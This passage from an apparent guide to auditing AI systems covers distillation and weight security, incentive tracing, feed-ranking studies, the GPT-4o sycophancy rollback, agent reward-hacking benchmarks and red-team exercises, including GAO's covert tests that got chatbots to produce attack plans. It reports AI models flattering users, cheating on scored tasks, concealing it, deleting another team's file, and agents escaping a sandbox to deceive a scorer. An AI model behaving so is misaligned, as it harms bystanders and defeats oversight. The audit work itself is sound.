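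A strong defence can also lead a copier to target other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and a rival lab's best model because its staff thought those had weaker protection. An auditor who checked only the newest model would have concluded that the defence had worked.

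### RAND's security levels for weights

Anyone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can run it without filters or monitoring. RAND counted at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had leaked by 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to attack, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

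| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Access logs, a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
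| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The hardware limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second takes nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Answers to customers are only text, so they are small enough to send easily within the limit.

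An auditor can use the levels to compare a company's defences with the attackers it says it expects. A company that expects foreign spies but has only SL2 protections has a gap that it should close or explain. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. The auditor should also look for forgotten copies, since a set of weights on a researcher's old server can make the protections on the main copy useless. If the owner has already published the weights, they no longer need protecting, and the company can spend the money on protecting its users' data.

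RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, and they depend heavily on expert judgement. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about what states can do. Most agreed that nobody really understood attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation. SL3 limits the number of queries from a single set of login details, but an attacker can get around this by using thousands of accounts. A rival could therefore copy a model's abilities by buying its answers, even if the company guarded the weights perfectly.

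Higher security levels also impose burdens beyond their financial cost. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels to the know-how behind a model, which someone can reveal in a short conversation. They find that protecting it against the most capable states could mean restricting employees' travel, remote work and communication. They leave each organisation to decide which secrets justify those restrictions.

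### Theft or ordinary competition?

Many people in the industry object to the word "theft". They argue that the copier pays for answers and learns from them, as companies have always learned from rivals' products. AI developers distil their own models all the time, and they trained those models on enormous amounts of text, mostly without asking the authors. In their view, a copier has at worst broken a contract. Fortune (2026) writes that Anthropic accused the three labs of violating "corporate law", but the statement it quotes mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

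Some American companies are wary of the labs' campaign. Caixin, in a summary it labels as AI-generated, describes a July letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose signatories include Meta and Microsoft. They call distillation an essential technique and ask for targeted legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to AI developers of all kinds, just as Anthropic has an interest in slowing its competitors.

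Chinese commentators go further. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who says the accusations are meant to hold China back. Their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, calls him a Chinese expert. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused of copying three months later.

The labs reply that they don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic objects to covert, unauthorized copying on an industrial scale, usually through fraud. It adds that its safeguards don't carry over to the copy, and that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects. The second claim is plausible because a model's general reasoning helps with almost everything, but it rests on Anthropic's own research. A copier could also add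 its own safeguards.

The contract argument is strongest for a company that opens an account in its own name, pays the bill and trains a model on the answers. It doesn't excuse paying with stolen cards, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers. An audit report should therefore record separately whether someone broke the terms, whether someone stole the access and whose conversations were passed along. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot's customers have good reason to complain even if distillation is legal.

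## Tracing the incentives a system creates

Someone considering copying a model weighs the gain against the cost and the chance of getting caught. People make the same kind of calculation about any system that can give them something they want, and most of them break no rules. Video makers learn what the recommender promotes, and job applicants learn which words get a CV past the screening software. An audit team has to work out what behaviour the system rewards, because it may not be what the owner wants.

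The team first names the quantity that the system is designed to raise. It then names what the owner cares about, for which that quantity is a proxy, as spending was for illness in the hospital software. Finally, it asks how each party involved could gain if the proxy rose but what it stands for did not.

The quantity a system optimizes can be hard to identify. Engineers may train the model on one metric, managers may use another to decide whether to launch a new version, and employees' bonuses may depend on a third. The launch metric deserves the closest look because, over many releases, the company keeps the changes that raise it, even if engineers trained the model on a different one.

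YouTube's recommender optimizes for watch time, presumably as a proxy for how much people enjoy what they watch. The entries below are guesses that an auditor would have to check.

| Party | What they gain from minutes that nobody enjoys | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | A distraction, and perhaps some regret | Ask them the next day whether they would choose the video again |
| Video makers, whose work the system scores | More views for stretching a short answer into a long video | Compare the length of similar videos over several years |
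| YouTube | More time in which to show advertisements | Ask whose targets include watch time |
| Advertisers | Little, since bored viewers probably buy less | Compare advertisements shown with sales |
| People with a sexual interest in children | Recommendations of more videos of children | Look at what the system suggests after such a video |

The advertisers' row is useful because it identifies someone with money who might want the metric changed.

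A team can trace its own incentives in the same way. In Vallor's story of the game company, the team's leaders set up rewards to build team spirit, but these end up encouraging careless design and discouraging people from raising concerns.

### When people adapt to the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a simple game between Jury, who designs a classifier, and Contestant, whom it judges. Jury moves first. Contestant knows the classifier and can, at a cost, change some of the facts it uses before the judgement.

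Write x for the person's original features, x′ for the altered ones, f for the value to that person of the resulting decision, and c(x, x′) for the cost of the change. The person makes the change when

f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′)

and, if several changes would pay, picks the one with the most left over. Jury wants decisions that are right for the original x, knowing that people will respond this way.

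Suppose an employer's software scores CVs out of 100, and everyone with at least 60 gets an interview, which is worth $200 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their scores by listing skills they don't have, which costs them $10 per point in time and fees. An applicant with an honest score of 50 can reach 60 for $100, so they pad their CV. One with 35 would have to spend $250, so they don't. Padding is worthwhile for anyone with an honest score above 40, so the employer interviews all the people between 41 and 59 whom it meant to turn away.

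The employer could raise the pass mark to 80. Only applicants with honest scores above 60 would then find it worthwhile to reach the mark, so the software would again select almost exactly the people the employer wanted. By Jury's standard this is an excellent solution. But an applicant with an honest 70 now has to lie to get an interview. Someone with 65 who must pay a consultant $20 a point gives up, while a fluent liar with 61 gets an interview. Jury's goal is only accuracy, so an auditor has to separately count what applicants spend.

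Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the difficulty of gaming it has a fairly simple structure. The general problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a classifier that small adjustments wouldn't improve. This result concerns the worst case, which is far from the situation of an employer with one pass mark. For a system with hundreds of inputs, it may be easier to change how difficult cheating is than to calculate a perfect response to it.

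Random checks are one way to discourage applicants from padding their CVs. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from earlier work. If the employer verified one CV in five and an applicant caught lying lost $500 in future opportunities, padding would cost an extra $100 on average. With the pass mark at 60, padding would then be worthwhile only for applicants who would score above 50 without it.

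Some of the changes candidates make are real improvements, but the model so far treats them all as tricks. Suppose a course that teaches the missing skills costs $15 a point, while padding the CV costs $10. Nobody would take the course just to get an interview. If the employer replaces the CV with a short work test that can't be padded, the course becomes the cheapest way to pass, and everyone who scores 47 or more has a reason to take it. Padding and the course both raise scores, but only the course gives the employer better candidates.

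The auditor should therefore look for the easiest way to raise the number, then ask whether it also raises what the number is meant to measure. Answering that question requires some knowledge of causes. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, a later paper by Miller, Milli and Hardt, makes this point in its title.

The model also assumes that people know how the classifier works. Most applicants rely on rumours, and some will pay for changes that do nothing. Auditors can use the rumours too. If consultants sell advice on beating a system, people probably gain from beating it.

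### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicting what users will do with them. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. The ranking uses these actions as a proxy for what people want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how good that proxy is.

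That February the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent ones, where a standard deviation is the typical spread among the recent tweets. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Among political tweets alone, the ranked ones were 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

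Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (by 0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So with political tweets, the company could increase time on the site while showing people less of what they said they wanted.

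The gap between the ranking and users' survey answers is awkward for a company that says it shows people what they value, even if the ranking can be defended. A defender could argue, perhaps correctly, that people in surveys describe themselves as they would like to be, and that someone who reads a quarrel to the end must be getting something out of it.

One possible fix is to rank tweets by what people say they want to see. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with about twenty tweets per person, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, so a site that ranked this way might reward writers for telling their allies what they like to hear. The researchers got a better result when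 they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, though each person's pool of tweets was small.

The audit compared tweets that people had already written, so it couldn't show whether they had learned to write angrily because anger brought them readers, which is the incentive an auditor would most like to measure. If they had learned this, the recent tweets would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the harm.

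To learn whether a ranking affects its readers, researchers have to change the ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without X's help during the 2024 US election campaign, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people and a language model to flag political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

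After three days of normal feeds, the extension spent a week moving the flagged posts down for some users and adding more of them for others. The control groups' feeds kept their usual order. People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate each change with at least three years of the recent trend in American politics. The first effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the researchers did not measure how long either effect lasted.

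### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

Chatbot developers also train on signs of approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

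OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

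OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

The update got through most of OpenAI's checks. Results on the standard tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, but no test that could affect a launch measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, who weren't the problem here. A small number of ordinary users also tried the model and seemed to like it.

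That trial had a flaw that auditors should look for in other trials. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just begun using as a reward signal. A model trained to win approval should do well on those measures, so the result was some evidence that the training had worked but very little that the answers were good for anyone.

The best warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI trusted its metrics over their unease, which it later described as the wrong call.

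By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

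In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A better measure might be whether people are still glad of the model's advice a month later. Collecting that data would be slow and expensive, which is probably why companies use feedback buttons.

### Agents that cheat at their tasks

Auditors can also ask what training rewarded in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. Developers often train agents on tasks that a program scores. The score is a proxy for the finished work, so an agent that finds a way to get the score without doing the work still collects the reward. NIST calls this "reward hacking" and says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

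In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are seven of the 20 models:

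| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, somebody asks the agent to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion freed up space, as requested, but harmed people who had never given the agent an instruction.

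Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it may explain smaller gaps. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. A company's own tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

An auditor who has the scores still has to find out why the agents behave as they do. Google built both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, so something changed between them, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the training tasks, the marking or something else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied 13 models, and a comparison of two related ones linked reinforcement learning to much more cheating on the same tasks. One pair isn't conclusive, but it gives an auditor reason to ask the developer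 how it marked the training tasks, whether the agent could reach the marking program, and what happened to runs in which the agent was caught cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low score does not guarantee that a model won't cheat on other tasks. The models may have been able to solve the standard tasks honestly but not the harder ones. Auditors should therefore include some tasks that the agent is likely to fail.

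Asking the agent what it did isn't enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it. The model's written reasoning is more useful. In Thaman's benchmark, it contained an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72% of cheating episodes, though a reviewer who relied on it would have missed the other 28%.

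Cheating on a test can affect people outside it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Taking the reward away

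Vallor also asks teams how to remove the rewards they find. For agents, the simplest method is to close the shortcuts. Doing this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

Instructing the agent not to cheat seems less dependable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, with and without such instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But cheating rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. MIRI's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes mention such an instruction in their reasoning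 and then ignore it.

The two experiments used different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, an instruction leaves the shortcut available and, in the terms of Hardt's model, barely changes the cost of taking it.

Few people profit when an agent cheats, so a developer has little reason to resist these repairs. A company that runs a feed may have more reason to resist, because the behaviour that the auditor objects to may bring in revenue. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X when they ranked hostile posts lower. However, people in that group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A drop of a sixth would matter to an executive, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it was due to chance.

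*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, whereas it usually grows by about 0.6 degrees a year. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, and their well-being didn't measurably change.

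Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That seems right for X, but on Facebook the rankings reduced time spent by 22 seconds a day, which is 1.2% for someone who spends half an hour a day on the site. If a company earned $100 billion a year in proportion to time spent, it would lose about $1.2 billion. The company would bear that whole loss, even though most of the benefit would go to the public.

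The benefit might also be larger if a platform made the change itself. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and its few thousand readers, spread across three very large sites, were too few to change the incentives of people who write angry posts. If the platform changed the ranking for everybody, those writers would lose some of their audience and might write something else. Stray and colleagues expect this, but no experiment with a browser extension can test it.

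### Why these findings are hard to act on

An engineer can usually reproduce a reported bug the same afternoon, and nobody argues for keeping it. A finding about incentives, however, describes a system that is working as its owners intended. The evidence is a small average difference across thousands of people, and the auditor cannot show that any single user suffered from it. Someone at the company probably also has a target that depends on that difference. Vallor writes that a company "gets whatever its incentive structures and chains of responsibility reward", and those incentives also apply to the people who receive the audit report.

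Like any other finding, one about incentives needs an owner with the authority to act on it, in this case someone senior enough to accept less watch time. It should also come with an estimate of how much watch time the change would lose, because without one managers can assume any figure they like.

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because the harm followed a single release and the previous version was ready to restore. A site that has ranked posts by engagement for years can't undo that by restoring a recent version of its software. Even OpenAI had launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

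The team also cannot close the finding permanently, because people will adapt to whatever the company rewards next. The best protection is probably a second measure that tracks the intended outcome more directly, such as a survey of a few hundred users a month later. The auditors compare it with the main number at each review. If the two diverge, someone is probably gaming the main one. The company has to keep the second measure out of training and bonuses, or it will become another proxy.

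## Testing the running system and reading the results

An audit team's lists of stakeholders, abuse scenarios, likely thefts and incentives are mostly guesses until somebody tests them against the running system. The testers can be invited experts, a crowd of volunteers, software, outsiders posing as customers, or ordinary users whom the team observes.

| Who tests | What they tend to find | What they tend to miss |
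|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Serious failures that take skill to cause or knowledge to recognise | Harms that nobody asked them to look for |
| A crowd | Varied failures, including ones tied to a language or culture | Failures that take days of work, and how often anything goes wrong |
| Software | Rare failures that need thousands of tries, and old faults that return after an update | Failures that nobody wrote a test for or that the scoring program can't recognise |
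| Covert outsiders | How the whole service treats a customer, including its account bans | Why a safeguard held or failed |
| Observed ordinary users | Everyday failures and annoyances | Rare attacks, and errors that the users don't notice |

Experts can catch failures that look fine to everyone else. A chatbot's advice on combining two medicines may read well but be dangerous in a way that takes a pharmacist to notice. But the company usually picks the experts and tells them what to look for. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) repeat three common complaints about in-house teams: the testers know too much about what they are testing, they work from the developer's categories of harm, and they are too alike.

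A crowd of volunteers is more varied than a company's own testers, which is why entrants in Twitter's bias contest found harms that its staff had not tested for. But volunteers look for whatever wins points or amuses them, so the number of failures they report is a poor measure of how common those failures are.

Automated testing tools can send the same thousand requests after every update, and newer ones adapt their requests to the answers they get. People still write the goals of these tests beforehand, and another program usually marks the results because reading them all would be tedious.

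A team can learn how often a failure happens in practice only by observing ordinary use. It can recruit people and watch them use the system, or sample the logs if its privacy rules allow. Neither method will reveal much about attackers, who are too rare to appear in a small sample.

Testing a live system can also cause the harm that testers are looking for. Anyone who had tested Grok's public account by asking for an abusive picture of a real person would have published that picture. Testers therefore need either private accounts and invented victims or a harmless task that resembles the harmful one.

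### Public exercises since DEF CON

The crowd format became well known at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. By the organisers' count, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, on subjects ranging from computer security to false information and human rights. They averaged about eight conversations each, so most attempts must have been short, and attacks that take hours to develop had little chance of appearing.

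One of the organisers was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier run Twitter's contest. It ran three more exercises in late 2024, which Kennedy and colleagues count among the largest public ones so far.

The first took place online in September and October, as part of a NIST pilot. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a television guide give away plots. The organisers wanted as many failures as possible. A contest like that probably favours someone who finds one easy trick and repeats it over someone who spends the same time on a single serious fault.

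The next exercise, held in person at the security conference CAMLIS that October, was much smaller. The organisers picked the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round and split them into two teams. Four companies submitted office software for tasks such as making video from text and answering questions about documents. The testers looked for failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks, and also had to say whether the list was useful for the testing. Asking them to judge the list answers a small part of Singh and colleagues' objection that organisers settle the important questions before the public arrives, but the testers still couldn't ask whether an office needed the software.

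For the third exercise, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator recruited people from nine countries to look for cultural bias in several languages. A crowd has its clearest advantage here, because a test team in California may miss an insult in Tamil. Kennedy and colleagues say the results helped the organisers build new benchmarks, and that Singapore's government is following up on the weak areas.

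Kennedy and colleagues include people from Humane Intelligence and the Singapore regulator, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Their short paper gives the enrolment and the rules but no count of failures, and it doesn't compare the crowd with a paid team given the same time. The case for public exercises still depends mostly on the variety of people who take part.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot is more informative because the testers used three methods on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had explained the purpose of each method. Scripted tests would check whether an application did what its maker claimed. Red teamers would find out how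 many failures they could cause and under what conditions the safeguards held. Field testers would use the application normally and report what they thought of it and what they meant to do next.

NIST didn't want its testers handling private data or instructions for weapons, so it used safer tasks that posed similar problems. The television guide had to discuss a series without revealing anything after a certain episode, much as other systems have to guard dangerous information. The meal planner had to adapt to allergies and diets, which represented the problem of systems serving some groups of people worse than others. The travel adviser represented systems that confidently state falsehoods.

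Using television spoilers as a stand-in for dangerous information makes tests safe and reusable, but companies put far more effort into blocking weapons advice than into blocking spoilers. An application that reveals spoilers is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model guards dangerous information. The applications were also more controlled than most live products. The rules required that testers be able to reset an application to the same starting point throughout the test. An auditor can't do this with a product that remembers its users and is updated every week.

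Seven annotators then judged 508 of the resulting dialogues. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly. NIST (2025) published the scores of three applications:

| Application | Scripted tests | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
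| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each had a different task. It also barred the entrants from making claims about their performance. The numbers in each row can be compared with care, and the application that looked riskiest depended on the test: the travel adviser in red teaming, the television guide in field testing, and the meal planner in the scripted tests. A reviewer who used only one method could have missed some of these risks, because the scripted tests found almost nothing wrong with the travel adviser and the meal planner looked least risky in field testing.

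### Why the methods disagreed

The meal planner's script had eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They asked for a vegetarian version, a budget of $50, enough food for eight people, no nuts, something safe for a person with coeliac disease, and food as raw as possible. The annotators gave the planner 9 out of 10 for failures of basic function and 7 out of 10 for poor responses.

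*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the NIST team, offers three possible explanations. Field testers may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the application may have handled automated requests badly, or the script may not have resembled the way people plan meals. If the testers missed errors, the meal planner is dangerous, but if the script was unrealistic, the planner may be fairly good.

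An auditor could tell them apart fairly cheaply by having a dietitian read the field testers' conversations. The annotators did something like this and scored those conversations 3.56, while the testers scored them 2.03. So the testers probably missed some things, but the gap is too small to explain the 6.30.

On the television guide, the disagreement went the other way, with field testers giving it a score of 5.00, worse than the annotators' 3.58. The field testers hardly complained of spoilers, scoring that risk at zero, but they gave 5.00 each for unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying answers. NIST counts it as a failure when an application withholds information it should give, as well as when it reveals information it shouldn't. The guide may have avoided spoilers only because its answers contained so little useful information. This is a guess from the scores, but a team that tested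 only for leaks would have had no reason to consider it.

These results come from a small number of people. According to Greenberg and colleagues, the scores draw on 196 annotated sessions, with opinions from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They say the meal planner's high scores came from small samples, and that the method does not yet show how uncertain a score is.

NIST used the highest of an application's three scores as its overall score, so the meal planner's is 6.30, although an average would have been 4.16. Taking the highest prevents two good results from offsetting a bad one, which suits a safety review. However, one noisy test can determine the overall score, and adding another method can raise the score but never lower it.

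The score also isn't a measure of harm, because it includes complaints about stilted conversation and padding. In field testing, padding was the worst item for all three applications, at about 7.4. To find out whether the meal planner might make someone ill, an auditor would have to go back to the separate answers on allergies.

Even judging whether an application had broken its rules was difficult. Annotators who reached that question answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times. The failure rate is therefore 25% if all the undecided cases were fine and 40% if none were. In a separate set of 267 judgements that NIST calls calibrated, the rate was 18%. Calibration may not explain the difference, because the two sets may cover different dialogues, but reporting only one of these percentages would make the failure rate seem more certain than it is.

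### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, an explosive attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. In under 12 hours, each chatbot gave the investigators information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

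*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a blog post by the technology executive Brinsa (2026), describes the method in more detail. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They would stop when a chatbot produced something that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without such a result. They began with prepared requests taken from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and every chatbot withstood them. They then improvised, using well-known ways round the safeguards that GAO sensibly did not publish.

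A software test built from the prepared requests would have recorded four passes. Getting a different result took a person who read each answer and thought about what to ask next, but that person didn't need to be an AI expert.

The investigators needed experts to assess the chatbots' answers, so they consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They didn't build anything, and for reasons of time and safety they didn't check every step. GAO calls a plan "viable" if someone could probably carry it out, which is a lower bar than showing that the attack would succeed.

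Because the investigators worked covertly, they tested each company's whole defence, including any monitoring for suspicious accounts. Secrecy also stops a company from treating testers specially, though a model may still detect that it is being tested. Every chatbot refused a request, removed material or suspended the account at some point. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day. By then the investigators had what they wanted. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or a fault, the usual difficulty for outsiders.

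The web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved is the main reason for concern. Giving a second team the same aim and only a search engine would have been a good way to measure it.

The test results can't be used to rank the chatbots. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran each test once and didn't disclose which chatbot gave which result. Knowing this would have helped little with ranking, because chatbots in different scenarios faced different tasks. One success in a single attempt is also weak evidence of how often a chatbot's safeguards fail. If they failed such an investigator only one time in five, a single test would still have a 20% chance of finding a failure.

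The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. GAO released its report on 18 November, about seven months after it chose the chatbots. By then the companies had replaced many of their models, so somebody should repeat the tests on the new ones.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that measure, more than 99% of the answers were acceptable, but the conversation as a whole still gave GAO what it wanted. OpenAI's and GAO's figures can both be right because GAO counted plans rather than individual answers.

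### What an attack success rate measures

The same difficulty affects the attack success rate, the most common number in AI red teaming. In the Microsoft paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two such rates can be compared. They treat a rate as an estimate of something, like a survival rate in a medical trial. If a trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, doctors couldn't use it to judge which drug was better, however many patients it had. They think many comparisons in AI red teaming have the same flaw.

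To understand what a rate estimates, a reader needs to know the threat model, the attacker's aims and the judge. The threat model describes who is attacking, what they know and how many tries they get. The aims are what the attacker wants the system to do, and the judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt worked. A five-year-old chatting with the toy panda for ten minutes and a teenager trying all afternoon to make it swear are different threat models, and the same toy could have a rate of 1% for the first and 90% for the second.

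Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study in which a new attack on a model succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers allowed the new attack 392 answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the older attack got one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show that the new attack is better, though it may be.

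They then sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary more. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was harmful. Another team had tested 17 specialised attacks on the same model with a similar number of tries. The best scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

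The aims can also make a success rate misleading. That other team's list had 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, succeeded at the first attempt without any attack. But one of the requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activity, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. An auditor who receives a success rate should therefore ask to read the requests.

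Some red teams don't need to measure a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one harmful answer can be useful as proof that the failure is possible, and PIRG's testers didn't need a rate to show that a toy shouldn't tell children where to find knives. Problems arise when people compare rates, for example to show that a repair worked.

### Many tries

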